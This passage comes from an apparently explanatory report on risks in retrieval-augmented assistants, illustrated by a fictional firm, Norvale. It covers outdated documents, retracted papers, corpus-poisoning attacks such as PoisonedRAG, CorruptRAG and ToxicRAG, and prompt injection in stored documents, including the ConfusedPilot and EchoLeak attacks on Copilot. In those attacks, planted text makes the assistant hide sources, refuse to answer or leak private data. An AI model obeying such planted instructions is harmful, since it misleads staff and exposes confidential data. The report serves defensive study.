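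The language models in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small. Larger and newer models may well do better, as Llama 3.1 70B did than its smaller version. But the conflicts in Wikipedia are easy to see because the old and new sentences are nearly identical apart from the changed fact. The conflict between Norvale's two procedures may be harder to see because they share hardly any words.

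### Papers that journals have retracted

Language models often fail to recognise retracted research when the text doesn't mark it as retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models wrongly answered no for 82% (GPT OSS 120B), 84% (Gemma 3 27B) and 88% (DeepSeek R1 72B) of the articles. They made only 28 false claims of retraction for 34,070 valid articles when given the title and abstract. A user who asks about an article's findings is probably even less likely to get a warning, because the question doesn't prompt the model to check for retraction.

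Earlier tests of ChatGPT gave similar results. Thelwall and colleagues asked it to evaluate 217 articles that journals had retracted or that journals or readers had flagged as doubtful, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They submitted each article 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or doubts. The model was GPT-4o mini, according to a 2025 article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The same article says other researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three.

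These tests mostly measure what a model can recognise from a text and its training, not how a retrieval system behaves. But Norvale's assistant faces much the same problem when it retrieves the engineers' solvent article, because the chunk contains the findings but no retraction notice. Thelwall concludes that models have little ability to recognise retracted studies unless they check online. An assistant limited to company documents can't check online, so somebody at Norvale would have to compare the saved papers with a list of retractions and record the result in the index.

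### When the date is wrong

Suppose an administrator moves Norvale's wiki to a new server and the software stamps every page with the date of the move. With a half-life of one year, the old procedure's score rises from 0.64 to 0.94 and the score of the contractor's comment rises from 0.62 to 0.91. Date weighting had ranked the correct procedure in the handbook first, but both wrong versions now outrank its score of 0.72, although their text has not changed. Correcting a spelling mistake on the old page would also reset its date, but would affect only that page.

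Yadav tested a very similar case in a system that tracks which value is current. The system first read 130 old statements and then the 130 new ones that replaced them, and it answered 98.5% of questions correctly. When Yadav fed in the old statements again, accuracy fell to 10.8%, because the system treated each repeated statement as a new update and restored the old value.

He also proves that no fixed rule can solve this from the values and their order alone. For example, two firms might each replace policy A with policy B, after which A appears again. At one firm, someone has merely re-saved an old file, so B still applies. At the other, management has reinstated A. The system receives the same sequence in both cases, A, B, A, so it must give the same answer, and that answer is wrong for one of the firms.

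Yadav worked around this by stopping the system from restoring any value it had already retired. This raised accuracy on the repeated statements to 97.7%, but the rule would keep the wrong answer at the firm that really reinstated A. To be right at both firms, the system needs a record that someone with authority made the change. Yadav adds that a document's text can't supply this record, since any obsolete or malicious page could claim to be the latest correction.

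Many real collections lack usable dates. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) relied on publication dates because the creation and update fields were too sparse or didn't match the period under study. Some of its date-based rerankings still caused very large drops in quality, which the paper attributes to poor weighting rather than to dates being useless.

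An and colleagues measured how much meaningless dates can harm retrieval by testing a method that adds a recency score to the similarity score. On facts that change, the method raised average precision, a measure of how high the correct passage ranks, from 62 to 78 out of 100. On facts that don't change, where the researchers had given every passage a random date, precision fell from 61 to 40. Norvale's wiki after the server move would resemble the second case. Carefully worded instructions to the reranker did better in the same experiment, with average precision of 79 on changing facts and 59 on stable ones.

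### When an old rule still applies

The newest document isn't always the right one, even if every date is correct. Suppose Norvale cut its payment period from 60 days to 30 in 2023 but kept 60 days for suppliers with older contracts. A clerk who asks when to pay one of those suppliers needs the old document. So does an auditor who asks which procedure applied in 2021. *Re3* (2025), a paper on searching texts by time, distinguishes finding text about the period in question from finding the latest version, and warns against preferring recent text indiscriminately.

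For such questions, the relevant date is when a rule takes effect. Finance might upload a new handbook in December for use from March, and the old edition remains correct until then. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents each clause's validity as an interval with a start date and an end date, and measures how far the date in the question is from that interval. The distance is zero if the date falls within the interval, and otherwise it is the gap to the nearer end. A larger distance lowers the clause's rank but doesn't exclude it.

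They compared this method with a strict filter that removes every document whose dates don't fit. Their test used 12,000 artificial questions in Korean about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service, including cases where an older rule still covers some people. The score below runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right documents are nearer the top of the first five results.

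| Method, with keyword search | Score |
|---|---|
| No use of dates | 0.21 |
| Strict filter, dates extracted by rules | 0.17 |
| Validity intervals as part of the ranking | 0.28 |
| Strict filter, perfect knowledge of the dates | 0.33 |

Strict filtering by date did worse than ignoring dates, but it did best of all when the dates were perfect, so the problem seems to be wrong dates rather than filtering itself. A filter with a wrong date removes the right document entirely, while a ranking only moves it down. The researchers built both the test and the winning method, and even 0.33 is a low score, so the order of the methods is more useful to an operator than the scores themselves.

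### Version filters and expiry dates

A system can also track versions explicitly. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) presents an index that links the successive versions of each document and records what changed between them. In a test of 100 questions about 34 files of software documentation, using the model DeepSeek-R1 70B, ordinary RAG answered 58% correctly and the version-aware system 90%. On questions that named a version, ordinary RAG answered 55% correctly and the version-aware system 100%, so ordinary retrieval often mixed up versions even when the user had asked for a specific one. The gain was smaller with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, where accuracy rose from 47% to 55%.

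Software manuals are an easy case because each one has a title and a version number. Norvale's wiki page and handbook have different titles, wording and owners, and they sit in different stores. The wiki's version history lists every edit to the page up to 2023 and presents the last one as current. The system can't detect that a document in another silo has replaced the page unless a person links the two or a model matches them correctly. Careful version control inside each store would not resolve the conflict, because the stores are isolated from each other.

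Expiry dates work without such a link. If the procurement team had given its page a two-year expiry date in 2019, the index could have dropped the page in 2021 unless someone renewed it. But the procedure applied until 2023, so the assistant would have had no procedure to offer for two years. For payment instructions, a missing answer is probably better than an outdated one, because the clerk is likely to ask a colleague, but it could be worse for an emergency shutdown procedure. Expiry dates also need attention that neglected stores don't get. Nobody set one on the 2019 page, and if an owner renews every page each year without checking it, the date becomes another false sign that the page is current.

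### How old errors hide new ones

Ordinary contradictions between documents make a planted falsehood harder to find. Suppose Norvale flags every question for which the retrieved chunks contradict each other. In one month, old pages and stray copies cause 500 alerts, and a forged page causes two. The forgery then accounts for 0.4% of the 502 alerts a reviewer has to read. If Norvale cleaned up its stores and reduced the ordinary alerts to 50, the forgery would account for about 4% (2 of 52).

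These numbers are invented, but an automatic detector can easily produce that many alerts. In Javadi and colleagues' medical collection, a classifier gave about 29% of the documents an average contradiction score of at least 0.8 out of 1 when it compared them with others retrieved for the same question. Some of these conflicts are surely false alarms, because the classifier scored each pair of documents by its most contradictory pair of sentences, but a reviewer would still have to read them.

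Date weighting can help an attacker, since a page edited yesterday gets almost the full recency bonus no matter who edited it. A clerk who has seen the assistant quote old pages will probably mistake a forged bank procedure for an outdated one and not report it.

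## False documents planted in a store

Norvale's 2019 wiki page misleads clerks by accident, since nobody wrote it to rank above the handbook or to influence a language model's answers. A fraudster who logs in through the contractor's forgotten account can write a page designed to do both. Every clerk who asks the assistant could then get the answer that a supplier's email is enough to change bank details, and the fraudster would only have to send an email in the supplier's name.

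Zou and colleagues precisely defined this kind of corpus poisoning in PoisonedRAG, which they first posted in 2024. Later researchers have mostly kept their definitions.

### What the attacker wants and knows

The attacker chooses target questions and, for each one, a wrong answer they want the system to give, called the target answer. They can add a few texts to the store for each question, but they can't read the other documents or use the language model that writes the answers. In the black-box setting, they also know nothing about the retriever. In the white-box setting, they have a copy of it, which is realistic when a firm uses a retriever that anyone can download.

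Zou and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a maximisation problem:

maximise over Γ: (1/M) × Σ 1[ LLM(Q_i, E(Q_i, D ∪ Γ)) = R_i ], summed over i = 1, …, M

| Symbol | Meaning | At Norvale |
|---|---|---|
| Γ | All the texts the attacker plants | The fraudster's new wiki pages |
| M | The number of target questions | 1, if the fraudster cares only about bank details |
| Q_i | Target question number i | "How do I change a supplier's bank details?" |
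| R_i | The target answer to that question | That the supplier's email is enough |
| D ∪ Γ | The genuine texts D together with the planted ones | The index after the connector's next nightly run |
| E(Q_i, D ∪ Γ) | The k texts the retriever returns for the question | The three chunks that go to the model |
| LLM(…) | The answer the model writes from those texts | What the clerk reads |
| 1[…] | 1 if the statement in brackets is true, otherwise 0 | 1 if the clerk gets the false procedure |

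The sum counts the target questions on which the attack works. Dividing it by M, the total number of target questions, gives the attack success rate (ASR). If the system gives the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 target questions, the ASR is 97%.

### The two conditions

An attacker who can't see the store or the model can't solve this problem directly. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced it with two conditions that each planted text must meet.

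The retrieval condition is that the retriever must return the planted text for the target question. For that, the planted text needs a higher similarity score than the genuine text ranked kth. In the earlier example from Norvale's index, the third chunk scored 0.79, so with k = 3 a planted page needs a score above 0.79.

The generation condition requires the model to give the target answer when the planted text is the only text in its context. The reasoning is that a text that produces the target answer alone is more likely to produce it alongside other texts. This is only an approximation, since the model may answer differently when the context also includes a genuine document that contradicts the planted text.

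The two conditions can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. Zou and colleagues compared their attack with attacks that met only one. For each question, they planted five texts and retrieved five texts from the store.

| Planted texts (Natural Questions) | Planted share of the retrieved texts | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Match the question but state no answer | 100% | 3% |
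| Optimised only to steer the model's output | 0% | 2% |
| State the false answer, with no tuning for retrieval | 48% | 69% |
| Meet both conditions | 96% | 97% |

The third row is probably the most worrying for an ordinary firm. Plain false statements succeeded on most questions without being adapted to the retriever, and on a second dataset, HotpotQA, they succeeded on every question. A text about the right subject often meets the retrieval condition without such changes.

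### What the 97% measures

The main experiment used 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, and a store of 2,681,468 genuine passages. With five planted texts per question, the black-box attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 97% on Google's PaLM 2 and between 88% and 97% across eight language models. With PaLM 2, the ASR was 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 91% on MS-MARCO, a collection of web documents.

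The researchers automatically counted an attack as successful if the target answer appeared in the system's reply. When they read the replies themselves, the success rate barely changed for PaLM 2 but fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4. The automatic count therefore slightly overstates the attack's success for some models.

The design also favored the attacker. The attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so the model usually saw almost nothing but planted text. The 97% therefore measures how often a model repeats a falsehood when it has hardly any other evidence. It doesn't show that the model prefers the falsehood to the truth. The models also dated from 2023 or earlier.

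In the same study, the researchers also asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. The retriever returned a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. Norvale's staff could therefore question a poisoned assistant on other topics every day and see nothing wrong.

### One planted document

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, objected that planting many texts takes effort and makes discovery more likely, so they limited the attacker to one text per question. That text then has to outweigh the genuine ones that support the correct answer, but there are often few of these. The researchers checked 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the top five texts supported the correct answer.

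In the CorruptRAG attack, the attacker instead claims that the correct answer is out of date and that the target answer has replaced it. Any genuine document that contradicts the planted one then looks like further proof that old information is in circulation. The attacker has to know the correct answer to make this claim.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions with one planted text and five retrieved texts. One version of CorruptRAG uses fixed wording for the planted text, and the other uses a language model to rewrite it into fluent prose.

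| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, cut to one text | 69% | 52% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed wording | 97% | 89% |
| CorruptRAG, fluent prose | 95% | 85% |

CorruptRAG scored between 84% and 98% on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO with the same two models. The larger model gave the attacker's answer somewhat less often in every test, but still did so most of the time.

This disguise works well at a firm like Norvale because its index really does contain outdated procedures. Neither the model nor the clerk is likely to single out a page that describes another as outdated. An operator may sensibly tell the model to prefer the newest information as a precaution against neglected pages, but this also makes the model more likely to accept the attacker's claim.

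### How the system's design changes the result

The experiments above mostly used the simplest kind of RAG, which searches once and answers once. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, May 2026) compared four designs, all using GPT-5-mini as the language model, with one planted document for each of 921 questions from Natural Questions.

The vanilla system passes the ten best passages to the model in a single step. In the agentic system, the model decides what to search for and can search again. A debate system called MADAM-RAG gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model, has the copies debate, and uses another copy to combine their answers. The recursive system collects every passage from the relevant articles, typically about 2,600 passages, and the model writes programs to search and compare them.

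Korn tested each design with the fluent version of CorruptRAG and with a plain false passage not tuned for retrieval. The plain passage also roughly represents ordinary errors, such as an outdated policy. The attack success rates (ASRs) below cover only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack.

| Design | Correct without attack | ASR, CorruptRAG | ASR, plain false passage | ASR, plain passage, when retrieved |
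|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 92.0% | 81.9% | 30.7% | 49.3% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 43.8% | 9.4% | 14.9% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 28.0% | 44.7% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The agentic system roughly halved the attack's success and raised the median response time only from 6.4 to 11.0 seconds. The recursive system did best against CorruptRAG but took 79.5 seconds. Its advantage may come from its method or from the much larger number of genuine passages, and the experiment can't separate the two. The debate system's figures are hard to interpret because it often failed to give a definite answer even without an attack and because Korn's version differs from the original.

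For the vanilla system, the gap between the two attacks was about 50 percentage points over all 921 questions. Korn attributes about 18 of those points to the retriever returning the CorruptRAG text more often, and 32 to the text's greater effect once retrieved. So what the attacker claims seems to matter more than how well the text ranks, at least when the plain passage already reaches the model in about 61.5% of cases.

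A system that searches repeatedly can also pass on the attacker's claims about outdated sources. When CorruptRAG fooled the agentic system, 63% of the wrong answers repeated some of the attack's wording about such sources, compared with 34% for the vanilla system. A clerk reading one of these answers would see both the false procedure and a false reason to trust it.

Korn presents this as the first test of agentic RAG against poisoning, but Zou and colleagues had already attacked a simple search agent. With five planted texts per question, their attack succeeded 72% of the time on Natural Questions. This suggests that letting a model run its own searches protects less well when an attacker can plant several documents.

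The comparison also suggests that using a newer model helps only a little. The target answer appeared in about 92% of replies from Korn's vanilla system, close to the 95% that Zhang and colleagues measured with the older GPT-4o-mini. Most of the apparent improvement comes from Korn's stricter count, which excludes replies that mention the false answer but give the right one. However, Korn used GPT-5-mini, a small model, and cites earlier work in which systems built on Anthropic's Claude resisted markedly better than others, so these rates may not apply to the largest models of 2026.

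### ToxicRAG

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested another attack with one document per question. The attacker again presents the falsehood as an update, but also invents a reason why the old answer no longer holds and claims that several authorities agree. The researchers tested four small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of three datasets.

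The ranges in the table cover the four models. The two right-hand columns show results from the researchers' own runs of the older attacks, with one document each.

| Dataset | Genuine passages in the index | ToxicRAG | CorruptRAG, fluent prose | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 86–91% | 73–77% | 30–46% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 74–80% | 55–63% | 22–46% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 61–63% | 58–62% | 34–43% |

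The indexes were tiny. For Natural Questions, the researchers kept only the passages associated with the target questions and discarded the other 2.7 million or so. They then added all 100 planted documents to the same index, which made nearly half of its contents false. An attacker who had written half of Norvale's wiki would have little need for a subtle method.

The figures are also unstable. Each comes from a single run, and the runs for different attacks may have used different questions. A later run in the paper, apparently with the same model, retriever and settings, scored 71% on Natural Questions, compared with 88% in the main run. That 17-point difference is larger than ToxicRAG's lead over the strongest older attack in any of the tests, so the ranking of the attacks is uncertain. The safer conclusion is that several forms of the "this has changed" story work on small models.

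On MS-MARCO, the retriever returned a planted document for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61–63%. The models therefore gave the false answer nearly every time the retriever returned a planted document.

### Topics, triggers and refusals

All these attackers knew the question in advance. Xu and colleagues separate such attacks from those aimed at questions or records the attacker can't list beforehand, which include attempts to extract data. They put 31 of the 64 attack papers they surveyed in this second group, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers. Most defences therefore address attackers like the fraudster who wants to corrupt the answer on bank details.

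In Topic-FlipRAG, an example of the broader kind, the attacker tries to shift the stance of the system's answers across a whole topic. A salesman for a solvent supplier might want every answer about solvents at Norvale to lean slightly towards his products, however the engineers phrase their questions. A reviewer who checked one of these answers would see a defensible opinion. She would have to compare many answers, preferably including some from before the documents arrived, to notice the pattern.

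In a trigger-based attack, the assistant uses the planted text only when the question contains a signal the attacker chose. BadRAG, which the survey describes, ties planted passages to natural triggers, such as a subject or expression that users might well mention. At Norvale, the trigger could be one supplier's name. An administrator who tested the assistant with a general question about bank details would get the correct procedure, and only the clerk who named that supplier would get the false one. Some researchers build the trigger into the retriever during its training, but an attacker who can only write to a wiki can't do that.

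Other attacks, such as Blocker and MutedRAG, plant text that makes the system refuse legitimate questions. A refusal doesn't tell the clerk anything false, but if the assistant stops answering questions about payments, she may look for the procedure herself and find the 2019 wiki page. Some refusal attacks give the model orders instead of false information, and these belong with hidden instructions.

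Attackers can also poison stores that don't hold ordinary text, such as knowledge graphs. These record facts as triples, made up of two things and the relation between them, such as a supplier, "delivers to" and a warehouse. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, added a few false triples per question, using only names and relations already in the graph so that the triples wouldn't stand out. The attacker didn't need to know the correct answer. The system retrieved at least one false triple for over 90% of the attacked questions, although the models sometimes ignored it because it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Models that were better at reasoning over the graph were also easier to mislead.

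### From test collections to a company's store

A success rate measured on Wikipedia questions can't simply be applied to Norvale, because the two settings differ in at least four ways. Some of these differences help the attacker and others help the defender.

A planted document's success depends heavily on how many genuine documents contradict it. When Zhang and colleagues added correct knowledge to what the model received, the attack success rate of PoisonedRAG with one text fell from 69% to 14%, but the rates for the two versions of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%. Correct documents defend well against a bare false claim but poorly against a claim that they are obsolete. Korn's study kept only questions for which a correct passage appeared among the first ten, so its figures apply only where correct documents exist. When a store has no correct document on a subject,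 the closest comparison is the original PoisonedRAG experiment, where planted text filled almost the whole context.

The attacker also has to anticipate the question, though not its exact words. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question five times after planting the texts, and the ASR fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. At Norvale, the fraudster can easily guess that someone will ask how to change bank details, since every firm with suppliers has to change them at some point. An outsider would find it much harder to predict a question about a failed batch of one instrument, but the former contractor would not.

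CorruptRAG also requires the attacker to know the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic because the attacker can ask the system before planting anything. An outsider can do that with a public chatbot but not with Norvale's internal assistant. They could still make a fair guess at the answer, because phoning the supplier back is a common safeguard.

Retrieving more chunks weakens an attack that relies on planted texts outnumbering genuine ones in the context. When Zou and colleagues raised k from 5 to 50 on HotpotQA, planted texts made up only about a tenth of the context, and the attack success rate fell from 99% to 41%. But CorruptRAG's success rate stayed similar when Zhang and colleagues raised k from 5 to 30. A larger k brought in the handbook in the example of Norvale's index, but it can only bring in documents that the store contains.

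The last difference is that GPT-5-mini probably learned many of the answers in Natural Questions during training, as Korn points out, and could sometimes answer correctly despite the planted text. Norvale's payment procedure was not in its training data, so the published rates may be too low for questions about private matters. Short factual answers were also the easiest to corrupt across Korn's four designs, while longer answers with several parts were corrupted less often. An account number or a deadline is a short factual answer, and a full safety procedure is closer to the longer kind.

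### Is a thinly populated silo easier to poison?

The main argument for this view is that a planted page needs a lower score to be retrieved. Suppose Norvale's assistant searched only the procurement wiki for questions about purchasing, and the wiki had just two pages on payments. With k = 3, the third place would go to a barely relevant chunk with a score of perhaps 0.50. A clumsy forgery could beat that score, whereas in the full index it would need more than 0.79. Once the forgery was in the context, little or nothing else there would contradict it, and the model would have no knowledge of its own to rely on instead.

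However, size alone seems to give a public corpus little protection. Zou and colleagues repeated their attack on a Wikipedia store with 21,015,324 texts, about eight times as many as before, and the ASR for the same Natural Questions targets was 95% instead of 97%. This is expected under the retrieval rule, because a planted text competes only with the few best matches for its question. Adding millions of passages on other subjects hardly makes it harder for that text to be retrieved. Zhang and colleagues' count of supporting texts suggests that a huge corpus can contain as few relevant texts for a given question as a small one.

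These results also limit how much worse a silo could be, since an attacker who already succeeds 95% of the time in a large store can gain at most five percentage points by moving to a small one. Any larger difference would have to come from less skilled attackers and ordinary mistakes. In Korn's test, success in those cases depended partly on whether the retriever happened to return the false passage.

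Much also depends on whether the assistant searches the silo separately. If one index combines all of Norvale's stores, as in the running example, a page planted in the wiki competes with pages from every other store, including the handbook and the supplier FAQ. The number of pages in the wiki then doesn't affect the planted page's rank, but the wiki still gives the fraudster a way in that nobody watches.

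A private silo has some protections that Wikipedia lacks. Outsiders can't edit it without an account or a leaked link, and they can't read it to learn how the firm words its procedures. A new page is also easy to spot in a wiki that nobody has edited since 2023, if somebody checks the list of recent changes.

Lu and colleagues come closest to measuring how a store's size affects these attacks. They built HotpotQA indexes with 1,000 to 100,000 genuine documents and found that ToxicRAG's success varied less with size than that of the fixed-wording version of CorruptRAG. But they kept the documents relevant to the target questions in every index and varied only the amount of unrelated text. A test of a thin silo would need to keep the planted text and the model fixed and vary the number of genuine documents that give the correct answer, starting from none.

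Small silos have not been shown to be easier to poison. The evidence makes this plausible for crude falsehoods in a store that the assistant searches separately. Silo size probably matters little if the attacker is skilled or the store shares an index with better ones.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Zou, Zhang, Korn, Lu and their colleagues attacked research systems built from public datasets. Lu and colleagues say they put no poisoned documents into a public search engine, a company's knowledge base or a commercial RAG system. These experiments show that the attack works under test conditions, but not whether, or how often, anyone has used it against a real company's store.

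A real case could also be hard to recognise. If the fraud at Norvale succeeded, investigators would find a forged supplier email and a clerk who had skipped the phone call. They might well record it as ordinary email fraud, because the clerk's mistake would look the same whether she had relied on a planted page, the old procedure or a faulty memory. Only a record of which chunks the assistant retrieved that day would point to the page.

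## Instructions hidden in stored documents

A fraudster who can edit Norvale's wiki could add a sentence telling the assistant to ignore the finance handbook whenever someone asks about bank details. They wouldn't have to invent a convincing false procedure. An employee who opened the page would find the sentence odd, but the assistant might follow it.

Hiding instructions in a stored document is a form of indirect prompt injection. It gives an attacker more options than planting a false fact, because an instruction can make the assistant hide a source, refuse a question or send private text out of the firm.

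### One stream of text

The model processes its whole context, including the operator's instructions and the retrieved chunks, as a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. The system can label the chunks as documents, but the labels are tokens too. Because the model is trained to follow instructions, an instruction in a chunk can influence its predictions much as the operator's instructions do.

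In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argued that many engineers misjudge prompt injection because they compare it with SQL injection, the flaw CodeWall reported in McKinsey's Lilli. In both cases, an attacker supplies data that the system executes as a command. But a database processes commands and values differently, so a developer can send them separately in a parameterised query, and the database will never execute the values, whatever they contain.

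A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can train it to prioritize the operator's text, mark retrieved text as data, or scan that text for injected commands. David C describes all of these as attempts to impose this separation on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a full remedy like the one for SQL injection.

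His argument is about guarantees, so it is compatible with training that makes successful attacks rare. But an attacker who can send emails for free doesn't need a high success rate. If one attempt in 1,000 works and the attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

David C suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a component with wide privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises firms to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do instead. If a firm can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

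### Limiting what the assistant may do

Attackers will sometimes fool the model, so the most promising defense is to limit what it can do when that happens. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary code, which work the same way whatever the model writes. For example, Norvale's payment system could reject any change to bank details that a second person hasn't approved.

He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Suppose the finance director asks Norvale's assistant a question and it retrieves the contractor's comment from the wiki. Under this rule, the assistant could do only what the contractor may do, so it couldn't open the unpublished accounts or send an email in the director's name.

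To apply the rule, the system needs a record of who wrote each chunk, but Norvale's index lists the author of that comment as an unknown contractor. A cautious system would treat the comment as a stranger's, which would protect the accounts but disable most of the assistant's functions every time an old page appeared in the results. This defence therefore restricts the assistant more often when data stores are neglected.

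Willison (2025) names three conditions that together allow data theft: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one should prevent the theft. An assistant for company documents needs the private data, and Norvale can't be sure that its unwatched stores contain no malicious text. The way to send data out is probably the easiest to remove, for instance by preventing the assistant from opening web addresses.

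None of this protects the clerk from a false answer. If the assistant tells her that a supplier's email is enough to authorize a change of bank details, she makes the change herself, with her own privileges, and only a safeguard in the payment system would stop her.

Another idea is to give the model two separate inputs and have it follow instructions from only one. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) consider this in *ConfusedPilot* and point out that documents often contain instructions the user wants followed. Norvale's handbook consists almost entirely of such instructions. An assistant that only answers questions could report the instruction to phone the supplier without following anything in the handbook. But an assistant that carries out procedures itself has to follow some documents, so it would still need a way to tell the handbook from the forgery.

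### Forged reports in Microsoft 365 Copilot

RoyChowdhury and colleagues attacked Copilot for Microsoft 365 with documents stored in SharePoint. Their attacker is an ordinary employee who can save a file on the company drive and share it with coworkers, but can't change other people's files or tamper with Copilot. In their example, a sales manager has written a true report that jacket sales rose, and a saleswoman shares a forged one saying they fell.

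The forged report did not work by itself, because Copilot described and linked to both reports, and the sales director who asked would probably have noticed the contradiction. The researchers then added one or more sentences addressed to Copilot.

| What the added text does | Copilot's response |
|---|---|
| Says the forged report overrides all others | Gives the false result and doesn't mention the true report |
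| Also asks Copilot not to cite the forged report | Gives the false result without a link to any source |
| Also labels the forged report confidential | Refuses to answer, although the true report carries no such label |

The second response omits the source link, which is how Norvale's clerk could tell that her answer came from the old wiki. The third is a failure of availability that a junior employee could cause with one shared file.

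In one of the sentences they tried, the researchers claimed that the report contains the most recent information and that everything else is out of date. CorruptRAG, the attack with a single planted document, uses much the same claim. There is no sharp line between a false claim about other documents and an instruction to ignore them, so a filter that looks only for commands would miss some of these attacks.

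The researchers also measured how quickly the attacks took effect. They put between 100 and 500 genuine documents on the subject into SharePoint and added forged ones equal to 1% or 10% of that number. Each attack on its own took between 74 seconds and about 12 minutes to change the answers. The second and third attacks worked faster if the first was already in place, taking between 38 seconds and just over two minutes. Even with 500 genuine documents and only five forged ones, Copilot began to ignore the genuine ones after about five and a half minutes.

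Copilot went on using a forged report for about 42 seconds after the researchers deleted it, or about 74 seconds if they kept the file and removed only the false text. Genuine documents persisted longer, for 164 and 183 seconds. In the answer printed in the paper, Copilot attributes the false sales result to the honest manager, but the link below it leads to the saleswoman's deleted file.

How long a forged page affects answers after someone deletes it depends on how often the system updates its index. If the delay is three minutes, a director would have to ask at just the wrong moment. Norvale's connector runs once a night, so a page that someone deletes at 9:00 would still affect answers for the rest of the day. If the connector doesn't detect deletions, the page could affect them indefinitely.

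A false answer can also outlast the index entry if someone saves it. Suppose the director pastes Copilot's answer into a planning document. The false result now appears under his name, in a file that contains no hidden instruction, and Copilot can retrieve it for others even after someone deletes the forged report. RoyChowdhury and colleagues showed that two of their attacks can follow one another, but they had no data on how often people save such answers.

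The paper's measurements cover timing, so they don't show how often the attacks fail. They also describe Copilot as it was in 2024. The study remains useful because it tested a commercial product with its safeguards switched on, and because the attacker needed only the ability to share a file.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending someone an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is their account of the flaw.

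*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a case study of an attack that used an email containing instructions for Microsoft's Copilot. The email read like ordinary business correspondence and had no effect until the recipient asked Copilot a work question and the system retrieved the email as relevant. Copilot then took sensitive text from material the recipient could open and put it into a web address in its answer. The recipient's software loaded this address automatically, as it would load a picture, which sent the text to the attacker's server. The recipient would have seen at most something like a broken image. The paper reports that the attack got past several safeguards, including a filter Microsoft had built to catch injected instructions.

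Copilot's permission checks did not prevent the theft, because Copilot ran on the recipient's behalf and read only what the recipient could read. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation", in which text from outside the firm makes the model use data from inside it. Under the rule about dropping privileges, Copilot would have lost access to the firm's files after reading a stranger's email, because the stranger has no access to them. The rule would also have prevented Copilot from answering many legitimate questions that involve both an outside email and an internal file.

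Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and customers didn't have to do anything. Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

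*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Copilot that a researcher discovered in February 2024. The attack began with an email and made Copilot search the victim's inbox, but the victim had to click a link before any data left. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. About six months later, Aim Security found EchoLeak, which also began with an email to a Copilot user but extracted data in a new way that needed no click. Given the earlier flaw, it seems too strong to call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to take data from an AI product in general use, as Reddy and Gujral do.

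A similar attack called ShadowLeak worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden text made the assistant look for sensitive messages and include their contents in a request to the attacker's web address. The request came from the assistant's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that monitoring on the user's computer or company network might therefore miss it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August.

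Both attacks used a mailbox as the data store, and almost anyone can send email to a mailbox. At Norvale, a shared mailbox for supplier invoices would be a good target, because an email from 2023 could stay there unread until a clerk's question matched it. An attentive employee might delete a strange message sooner, but the EchoLeak email was written to look normal. Aim Labs, the company's research group, warns that any application that gives untrusted text to a language model might have the same weakness. The company sells a product to prevent this, but the warning is consistent with David C's argument.

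### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is Atlassian's assistant for Jira and Confluence, and it can also search other companies' products through more than 50 connectors. Two security firms published attacks on Rovo in August 2026.

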